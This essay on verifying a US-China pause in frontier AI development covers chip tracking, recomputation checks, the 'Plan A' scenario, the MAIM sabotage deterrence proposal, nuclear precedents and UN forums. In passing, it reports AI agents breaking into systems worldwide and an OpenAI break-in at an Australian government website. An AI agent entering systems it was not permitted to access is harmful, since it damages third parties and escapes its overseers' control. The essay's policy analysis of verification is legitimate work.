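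National intelligence agencies would look for what the declarations left out. They already use satellites to find large data centres and power plants, and they can recruit informants. Harack and colleagues think these methods can reveal a rival's activities in outline, but not exactly what its computers are doing. They could also miss a training run spread over several small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, so they would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings.

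### Finding out what the chips are computing

A data centre full of declared chips could still be training a banned model. Recomputation is one of the main methods for detecting this. Devices on the network cables record everything that enters and leaves a group of chips. The operator hands over a digital fingerprint of each record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. Inspectors pick some of the records at random, and a separate computer runs the declared program on the same inputs. If its outputs differ from the recorded ones, the chips may have been doing undeclared work.

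The inspectors need to repeat very little of the work. If they recheck one computation in a thousand, a cheat who fakes 5,000 computations has less than a 1 percent chance of escaping detection. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that this kind of spot check suits agreements between governments, because a government trying to cheat in secret fails if inspectors catch it even once. However, one mismatch may not prove cheating, since the operator can blame a technical fault.

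Recomputation could expose secrets, because the computer that repeats the work has to handle the developer's code, its model weights and its customers' messages. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the two countries would build and guard together, with neither able to read the other's data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, describes a design that relies more on isolation. The design would cut the equipment off from outside networks and repeat the work on several kinds of computer, so that a hidden flaw in one kind could not by itself fool the inspectors.

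A cruder method makes training difficult instead of detecting it. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can leave a group of, for example, 128 chips. Text answers to customers contain little data, but groups of chips that train a large model together constantly exchange updates to its weights. At 10 megabytes a second and one byte per weight, a full update to a model with a trillion weights would take about 28 hours to send, while ordinary training exchanges updates several times a minute. Inspectors could enforce the limit without seeing any code. But researchers are developing training methods that exchange far less data, and a limit high enough to allow video output might also allow some of these methods.

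*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes several alternatives. Some AI chips already offer "confidential computing", in which the chip runs a program inside an encrypted area and certifies which program it is. This requires trust in the manufacturer, gives little protection against an attacker who can physically tamper with the chip, and does not yet work well for the largest models. A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove mathematically that it ran a particular program without revealing the weights. Producing the proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude more computing than the task itself, though researchers are narrowing the gap. Sensors that measure power use show only roughly what a data centre is doing, but rivals may accept them more readily because they reveal less.

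These methods are not yet ready to police a pause. In spring 2026, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* listed three standards, at least one of which a system would have to meet, and knew of no prototype that met any of them:

- Account for more than 95 percent of the chips' computation.
- Wipe their memory every few minutes.
- Recheck outputs so thoroughly that hidden messages could use less than 0.01 percent of the channel.

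In an early test by the engineering company Amodo Design, provably wiping one rack of chips took about 24 hours and still missed some of the memory.

Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused effort. New features inside the chips would take years to spread and would be hard to trust, because nobody can examine the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

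### Asking the people who work there

An engineer may know things that no power sensor could show, such as whether a secret project exists, who ordered it and what it is for. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work well for checking many kinds of promise, and governments could set them up fairly quickly. Harack and colleagues would not rely on them alone, because people can be unreliable and inspectors can be spies. In either country, an engineer who revealed a secret military programme would also risk a long prison sentence. Defectors did expose the Soviet germ weapons programme, but only 17 years after Moscow had signed the treaty banning such weapons.

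Since every verification method has gaps, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines six largely independent ones, some based on chips and others on people. A country that cheated would then have to defeat several at once.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* introduced one of the most detailed designs for a verified pause in July 2026. Plan A is a year-by-year scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the advice as "slow everything down", but companies would still build more capable models in the early 2030s:

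- In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race, and start to bring the world's AI chips under joint control.
- From 2030 companies train new models in monitored data centres. A ceiling limits how capable the models may be, and both countries raise it at the same rate.
- In 2035 they pause at the level of top human experts and use these models to work on safety, among other problems.
- In 2040 they restart, if they are confident that they can control more capable AI.

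Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how the two countries could monitor AI chips. Its writer, Scott Alexander, contributed some of the plan's text, so he is not a neutral judge of it. Auditors from both countries would watch the few factories that can make advanced AI chips, and the factories would sell only to licensed customers. The two governments would trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. They would then move the chips to "whitesites", licensed data centres that the other country's auditors could enter. Monitoring equipment there would show what the chips were doing. Alexander thinks this equipment could be ready in one or two years and has recommended grants to organisations developing it.

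The group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. A comment under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* quotes a more detailed estimate that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029. By Epoch AI's figures, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would amount to 0.15 to 0.8 percent of that total. The low end of the group's range therefore looks optimistic unless most of those chips turned up at declared sites.

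A hidden project with so few chips would progress slowly. The AI Futures Project guesses that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would take six times as long with a tenth of the compute. If the same ratio held for a further tenfold cut, a hidden project with a hundredth of the compute would take 36 years to do what an open project did in one. The group's range for the ratio, 3.5 to 8, gives about 12 to 64 years.

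Stolen model weights or a much more efficient algorithm could shorten that time considerably. Because algorithms can leak to a hidden project and data centres cannot, Plan A holds back progress in algorithms and lets declared compute grow. This protects against secret cheating, but the extra compute is "dry tinder" that would fuel a race if the agreement broke down. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, has raised this problem, and the group lists limiting compute instead as an option worth studying. In Gan's main example, compute growth during a pause also makes monitoring too expensive to sustain an agreement after about 19 months, whereas Plan A's pause lasts five years.

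The politics look harder than the engineering. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan assumes an American president can quickly compel laboratories, reorganise data centres and bind the country for a decade. But the laboratories are private companies that could take their complaints to court, and Congress controls the money. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan mostly lets each country see what the other is doing. Which training methods to ban would still depend on who had more bargaining power.

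Some readers also called the chip controls a global surveillance system. Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the rules would cover specialised AI chips, and that a secret training run on scattered devices is implausible. This defence is reasonable for now, but he expects that academic-grade hardware will eventually be enough to train dangerous AI. He therefore thinks the two countries must achieve what they want from the deal within a few decades. He shortens that deadline to a decade or two because the agreement itself could fall apart. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, suggested a more modest start in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The United States could regulate its own companies first, invite China to match the rules, and build the verification devices in the meantime.

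### Openness can make a country easier to attack

Both sides in an arms race could save money by agreeing to limits, and inspections could expose cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that governments seldom make such agreements because inspectors learn too much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that they shift the balance of power, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

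Some invented numbers show how the model works. Suppose that in each period a cheating country has a 10 percent chance of secretly completing a weapon worth 50 to it, and that each attempt costs 1, so cheating gains it 4 on average. Without inspectors, its rival has a 20 percent chance of noticing an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The cheating country therefore loses the benefits of the agreement 28 percent of the time, either because it finishes the weapon and everyone sees it or because the rival notices first. Those benefits must be worth about 14 (4 ÷ 0.28) to deter it. If inspectors raised the chance of noticing to 80 percent and changed nothing else, benefits worth about 5 would be enough. But inspectors may also make the country easier to attack, and its rival might then do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement.

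Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it still had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which spies could count without the other side's permission. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

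For data centres, how severe the trade-off is depends on what inspectors check. Counting chips reveals a site's location and size, which a rival probably knows already if the site is large and commercial. Checking computations is much riskier. An inspector who copied the weights of an unreleased model would give the rival part of the lead, and one who saw the power and cooling systems would know what to attack. Intelligence agencies and armed forces would also not want a rival to see what they use AI for. A cap on the number of chips is therefore the closest AI equivalent of the warship limits, though satellites cannot count chips inside a building.

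Digital checks can show whether a country is complying without revealing its secrets, which a tour of a military base cannot do. Harack and colleagues favour designs in which inspectors learn whether a computation broke the rules but never see the data. The researchers also recommend keeping AI data centres away from secret military sites, and suggest that waiting before inspecting a computation could make the check less of a security risk. All this depends on monitoring equipment that leaks nothing, which is hard to guarantee now that AI models have become so good at finding flaws in software.

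*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a stricter draft treaty from MIRI, acknowledges that verification might leak sensitive information but says a race is more dangerous. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so serious harm to security would make a long pause even harder to sustain.

Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by unrest can lead rivals to take the risk of an agreement. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings tend to accept light monitoring, while those that had expected deception may risk intensive inspections. A new American president will take office in January 2029, the year Plan A's agreement begins, but Vaynman's theory doesn't predict that this change would be enough to produce an agreement.

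### What nuclear inspections achieved

Nuclear arms control provides the best evidence that rivals can accept inspections, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares it with AI. Nearly every country has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Each of these countries declares its nuclear material, and international inspectors measure the material and monitor the sites with cameras. Intelligence agencies alert the inspectors to sites that a country may not have declared. Under some treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union also exchanged lists of their missiles, then checked them with satellites and on-site visits. An international network of about 300 sensor stations detects sound waves and particles from nuclear tests.

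The strongest version of each verification system has no known major failure, but countries are known to have attempted only a few serious violations under those versions, and any undiscovered ones would not appear in the record. Earlier and weaker systems did fail. Inspectors who concentrated on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection, after which governments greatly strengthened the rules. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons had no inspections.

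Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the secrecy problems and costs of checking large AI training runs could be no worse than those that governments accepted for nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear bases were. Baker also recommends that governments start with a limited system and expand it, because the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. The two countries let inspectors check intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, which mattered more to them. For AI, inspectors might begin by counting chips at a few commercial data centres.

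The comparison with nuclear inspections has limits. An employee can copy model weights onto a drive, which is impossible with uranium. A cluster of chips can also switch from serving customers to training a model far faster than a power plant's fuel can be turned into a bomb, so occasional inspections would not be enough. Baker adds that governments treated AI security as a fairly low priority in 2023 and would probably not accept inspections as costly as those for nuclear weapons. They may accept costlier ones now that AI agents have broken into systems around the world.

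### What to do about a cheat

The mildest response to a violation is to resume development. A country can do this alone, but it comes too late if the violator has already pulled ahead, and it restarts the race that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

A government could first respond to a violation with sanctions, such as cutting off chips, software or access to American or Chinese models. The US already restricts chip sales to China, so it would have more to withhold if an agreement first allowed some of those sales. Under Plan A the two countries jointly control the supply of new chips, which would make a cut-off easier to enforce, but a country with enough hidden chips could carry on. An agreement could also require enforcement built into the hardware, for example chips that stop working unless somebody renews their licence, though each country would then worry about who controlled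 the licences.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on a more aggressive threat. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang is now chief AI officer of Meta. They argue that if one country tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, because they would be in danger whether the country controlled its AI or lost control of it. A rival might begin with covert operations that spoil a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Fear of sabotage would keep each country from trying. They call this arrangement "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

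Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, already describes the situation, since data centres are fairly easy to damage. To keep it stable, they want governments to tell each other in advance which actions would lead to which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside. This approach requires neither a treaty nor trust between rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that this kind of deterrence would slow both countries down rather than speed them up as a race does.

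But the threat could cause the war it is meant to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if laboratories became very hard to hack or otherwise sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, a dangerously unstable situation. A strike on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory. A government might also strike early, before its rival finished protecting its data centres.

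It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. Unlike a nuclear explosion, a bid for dominance through AI might look much like ordinary commercial research until late in the process. Training runs also fail by accident, and a government that expected sabotage could blame its rival for a software bug. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want clear thresholds, but they list defining them among the "wicked problems" that have no purely technical solution. Inspections would make an attack based on a false suspicion less likely, but they would also give each military a better list of targets.

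## Would a global compact work better than a deal between two?

A global compact on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China, and both are unlikely to join one before agreeing with each other. A deal between the two would be quicker to negotiate and easier to check. But some guardrails fail if only two countries keep them. If only the United States and China banned the use of AI to make biological weapons, for example, a terrorist could use a model from a third country.

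### What the Security Council heard

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). France convened it and invited the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face to speak. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (Dunya News, 2026) reported that Bangladesh's foreign minister counted 128 delegations that raised AI at the UN in 2026, up from five in 2022.

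Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that every country first accept small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and finally a global alert system.

The order of the steps is slightly odd, because an alert system needs much less trust than verification. Washington and Beijing announced their own incident channel within days of the speech, but neither can yet check that the other has paused. The first step would also add less than it seems, since the Biological Weapons Convention already bans such weapons regardless of how they are made. A new ban would matter mainly if it required governments to have models tested for their ability to help with pathogens and to keep dangerous models off the market.

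Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for testing models, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted rapid incident reports and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face worried more about a few companies and countries controlling AI than about powerful AI itself. His company hosts open models, so it has a commercial interest in that view. But Roytburg notes that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the testing and verification requirements that Altman and Amodei want. A global standard could extend that advantage worldwide, and it would be harder to repeal than a national law. Altman said that the standards should not lock in the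 current leading companies.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a global framework with broad consensus and for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he objected to exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides. He wanted better regulation and emergency response but, in Xinhua's account, did not ask anyone to slow down. Beijing gives up little by supporting a global framework while Washington rejects one, so the speech is weak evidence of what China would sign.

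Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated the refusal in the Council but offered allies and partners a share in the technology's benefits. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, by contrast, promised to seek a single set of global standards and to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). The United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)* reports that Britain's deputy prime minister had told the Council a year earlier that the only way forward was "resilience".

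### What the existing bodies can require

The Security Council can give orders to every UN member. In 2004 it required all of them to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other private groups. But the United States and China each have a veto, as do Britain, France and Russia. *Aware but Unwired*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, reports that the Council has so far held debates on AI and issued statements. American policy has changed a good deal since December 2024, when the United States convened the Council's second formal meeting on AI (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*).

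The General Assembly created two advisory bodies in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research in a yearly report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for governments, companies and others. Neither deals with military AI or can require anything of a state. The United States was one of two countries to vote against the panel's membership in February 2026. At the Dialogue's first full session, in Geneva that July, Secretary-General António Guterres called for harmonised global rules, according to Pakistan Today's *UN chief calls for global AI rules* (2026), but the Dialogue has no power to write them.

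An advisory panel can still be useful. The UN's climate panel has no power over governments either, but its first report, in 1990, gave them a common account of the science before they negotiated the 1992 climate treaty. The AI panel could give governments a similar scientific basis for the thresholds an agreement would need, such as the point at which a model gives real help to someone making a pathogen.

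China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Fu called it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI, described it as an open platform and invited more countries to join, but mentioned no duties for members. Beijing presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI. For now it looks more like a development club than a regulator, though its members might adopt Chinese technical standards along with Chinese models.

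The network of national AI safety institutes grew out of Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The Cairo Review credits this process with linking the institutes to the leading laboratories so that they could study how to test whether models could help with weapons or cyberattacks. The network cannot order a country to test anything. China is not a member, although it presented its own counterpart to the institutes in Paris in February 2025. The institutes can still examine Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission, as American and British evaluators did with Kimi K3.

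Only the effort on weapons is now heading towards written rules. At a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write the text, but governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

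Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI in a single meeting but produced no agreed text. The Geneva talks will be much slower, but if they succeed, they will produce a public text that other armies can adopt too.

### Why two countries can move faster

Two governments can trade concessions directly. Washington might relax a chip control if Beijing admitted inspectors, and nobody else could block the exchange. The Geneva conference works by consensus, so a single government can hold up the text or weaken it. According to a Stimson Center commentary on the Council's 2025 debate, the UN designed many of its procedures in the era of telegrams. Geneva has allowed two years for drafting. Amodei told the Council that AI could barely write a line of code four years ago and now writes most of Anthropic's (Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*).

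The UN can act faster when a danger is vivid, though. Governments adopted the convention on reporting nuclear accidents only five months after Chernobyl.

The United States and China also have most of the relevant hardware. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI supercomputers found that about 75 percent of the computing power was in the United States and 15 percent in China. Those shares have probably changed since, as other countries have built data centres, but a cap that both countries followed would still cover most frontier training.

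Monitoring and enforcement are also simpler between two countries. Each has one rival to watch, knows whom to blame for a violation and can retaliate by resuming its own work. In a global compact, members might argue for months about who should respond. A compact would also involve more inspectors from more countries, any of whom might leak model weights or learn how to attack a data centre.

But the work of inspection doesn't grow in proportion to the number of members. Nuclear inspectors cover nearly every country, but most countries have very little to inspect. The same would be true of AI, since few countries have a data centre large enough to train a frontier model.

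### What two countries cannot cover

A joint American and Chinese pause would leave everyone else free to continue. In Gan's main example, a country six months behind takes about a year to catch up with a leader that has stopped, and other countries are presumably further behind than China is. A one-year pause could therefore work with two signatories, but a pause of several years, like the one in Plan A, would work only if the two countries kept enough chips away from everyone else.

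They would need help to do that. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips using machines from the Netherlands, and the memory comes largely from South Korea. Washington can put pressure on these suppliers without a treaty, but the pressure causes resentment. The Cairo Review wrote in 2025 that American export controls had dragged in the Netherlands and Japan "unwillingly" and that both were still resisting parts of them. If the suppliers helped to write an agreement, they would have more reason to enforce it.

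A UN compact would leave out Taiwan, which is not a UN member and whose signature Beijing would not accept as that of a state. Negotiators could copy the World Trade Organization's approach, which let Taiwan join as a "customs territory", or Washington could make a separate arrangement with Taiwan's chipmakers.

Open-weight models are harder to contain than chips because a model released in one country becomes available in all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that several countries, including the United States and China, can build a model that helps people make pathogens, and that each has a 5 percent chance a year of a developer there publishing the weights. With three such countries, the chance of at least one release is about 14 percent a year. A perfectly effective ban in the United States and China would cut it to 5 percent. With ten such countries, the chance is about 40 percent,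 and the same ban would cut it only to 34 percent. A bilateral ban on such releases is therefore most useful now, while few countries can build these models, and a wider ban will matter more as others catch up.

Wars and accidents involve other countries too. Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan told Borenstein and Peltz that a Russian drone had chosen its own target and killed three Ukrainians in August 2026. No promise between Washington and Beijing would have applied to that attack. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reported that OpenAI's break-in at an Australian government website happened in June. Australia learned of it only months later, according to a headline in The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). An incident channel between the United States and China would not have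 helped, because it would not have required either government to tell a third country.

### Would safety rules become a way to withhold technology?

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, warned the Council that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". If a few countries set the pace and restricted the rest, he said, a safety agenda could become a strategy of "technological exclusion" (Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026)). He still wanted people to control the speed and nature of future AI capabilities, but through a forum open to every country.

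His government is a founding member of China's new organisation, and Beijing also wants looser chip controls, so the warning partly serves Chinese interests. But other countries share the complaint. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo told the Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing.

The fear also has a recent basis, since the June restrictions on Anthropic's two best models shut out even America's allies. American officials could answer that they were protecting national security, but a foreign hospital that lost access could not tell whether the models were restricted because they were dangerous or because they were competitively valuable.

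Safety rules are meant to deny people some abilities. Nobody should be able to download a model that walks them through making a pathogen, whether they live in Karachi or Chicago. A fair test of such a rule is whether it withholds the same ability from users at home. Moonshot's removal of hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro passed this test because it weakened the model for Chinese users too. The June restrictions failed it, as do chip controls, which are also much broader because the same chips run medical software and weapons research.

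A compact could reduce the fear by pairing its restrictions with benefits, such as access to tested models or computing time for countries that follow the rules. This would also give countries without frontier developers a reason to enforce the rules against foreign companies that wanted to build there.

### Starting with two and letting others join

The United States and China could also agree on core rules first and let other countries join later. The 1963 treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests is a precedent. American, Soviet and British negotiators settled it in less than two weeks that July, after years of failed talks, and more than 100 countries signed within months. Most of those countries had no nuclear weapons, so they had no tests to give up. France and China, which were building their arsenals, refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

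The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required more of newcomers, who had to give up nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the draft, but other governments obtained promises that they would get help with civilian nuclear power and that the nuclear powers would eventually disarm. Nearly every country joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

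In both cases the core agreement spread quickly among countries that gave up little, but failed to restrain those that most wanted the technology. An AI agreement would probably meet the same resistance from countries that hope to have their own frontier developers. They might join if membership brought chips and models they could not otherwise get. But the two powers now weaken that incentive by competing for partners. Kratsios offers the benefits of American AI and Beijing offers shared Chinese AI, and neither will want to attach strict safety conditions if the other doesn't. The two powers could solve this by agreeing to set the same conditions.

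Other governments may also see a core agreement written by two superpowers as a cartel. Dar told the Council that decisions about the risks of AI could not rest with "a handful of companies or capitals", and Plan A would leave those decisions largely to two capitals. Opening the agreement to other countries after ten years would not satisfy him. The two governments would do better to publish the terms for joining at the start and let the UN panel, which includes scientists from many countries, advise on the thresholds.

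Britain's G20 presidency could provide a forum larger than a two-country deal but smaller than a global compact. The group includes the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, so it covers most of the chip supply chain apart from Taiwan. Its decisions are not binding, and Washington has already asked it not to govern AI. But a summit could endorse testing methods that the United States and China had worked out together.

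### Which guardrails suit which forum

Whether a global compact would work better than a deal between two countries depends mainly on how many countries could cause the harm and how much the parties would have to reveal to each other.

| Guardrail | Where to start | Who else has to join |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | The US-China channel | Any country whose networks an AI agent might enter |
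| Methods for testing models | The safety institutes, together with China | Countries with developers near the frontier |
| Ban on AI help with biological weapons | The Security Council | Everyone |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | The nuclear-armed states | Nobody |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | The Geneva talks | Any country that makes or buys the weapons |
| Cap or pause on training | The United States and China | Chip suppliers at once, other developers if it lasts for years |

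The promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control looks like the easiest to extend to more countries. Britain, France and the United States made this commitment in 2022, and China affirmed it in Lima in 2024. In November 2026 Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons, told the Security Council that nuclear decisions must remain strictly under human control, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). No country would have to admit inspectors, but without inspections the promise would be impossible to check.

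A pacing rule is the hardest case, because it needs intrusive checks and would hold back whoever signed it. Negotiating it first among 193 countries would add years before the US and China, the two that matter most, accepted any limit. But a deal between those two that left out the chip-supplying countries would leave the main means of enforcement with governments that had made no commitments.

Trump's opposition to global control of AI does not rule out a global ban on AI help with biological weapons. Kratsios objected to a new governance structure, which such a ban would not need. The Security Council could extend its 2004 order by requiring every government to make its developers test whether their models can give this help before releasing them. Trump might claim the idea as his own, since he told the General Assembly in 2025 that his administration would lead an international effort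 to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, with AI helping to verify compliance.
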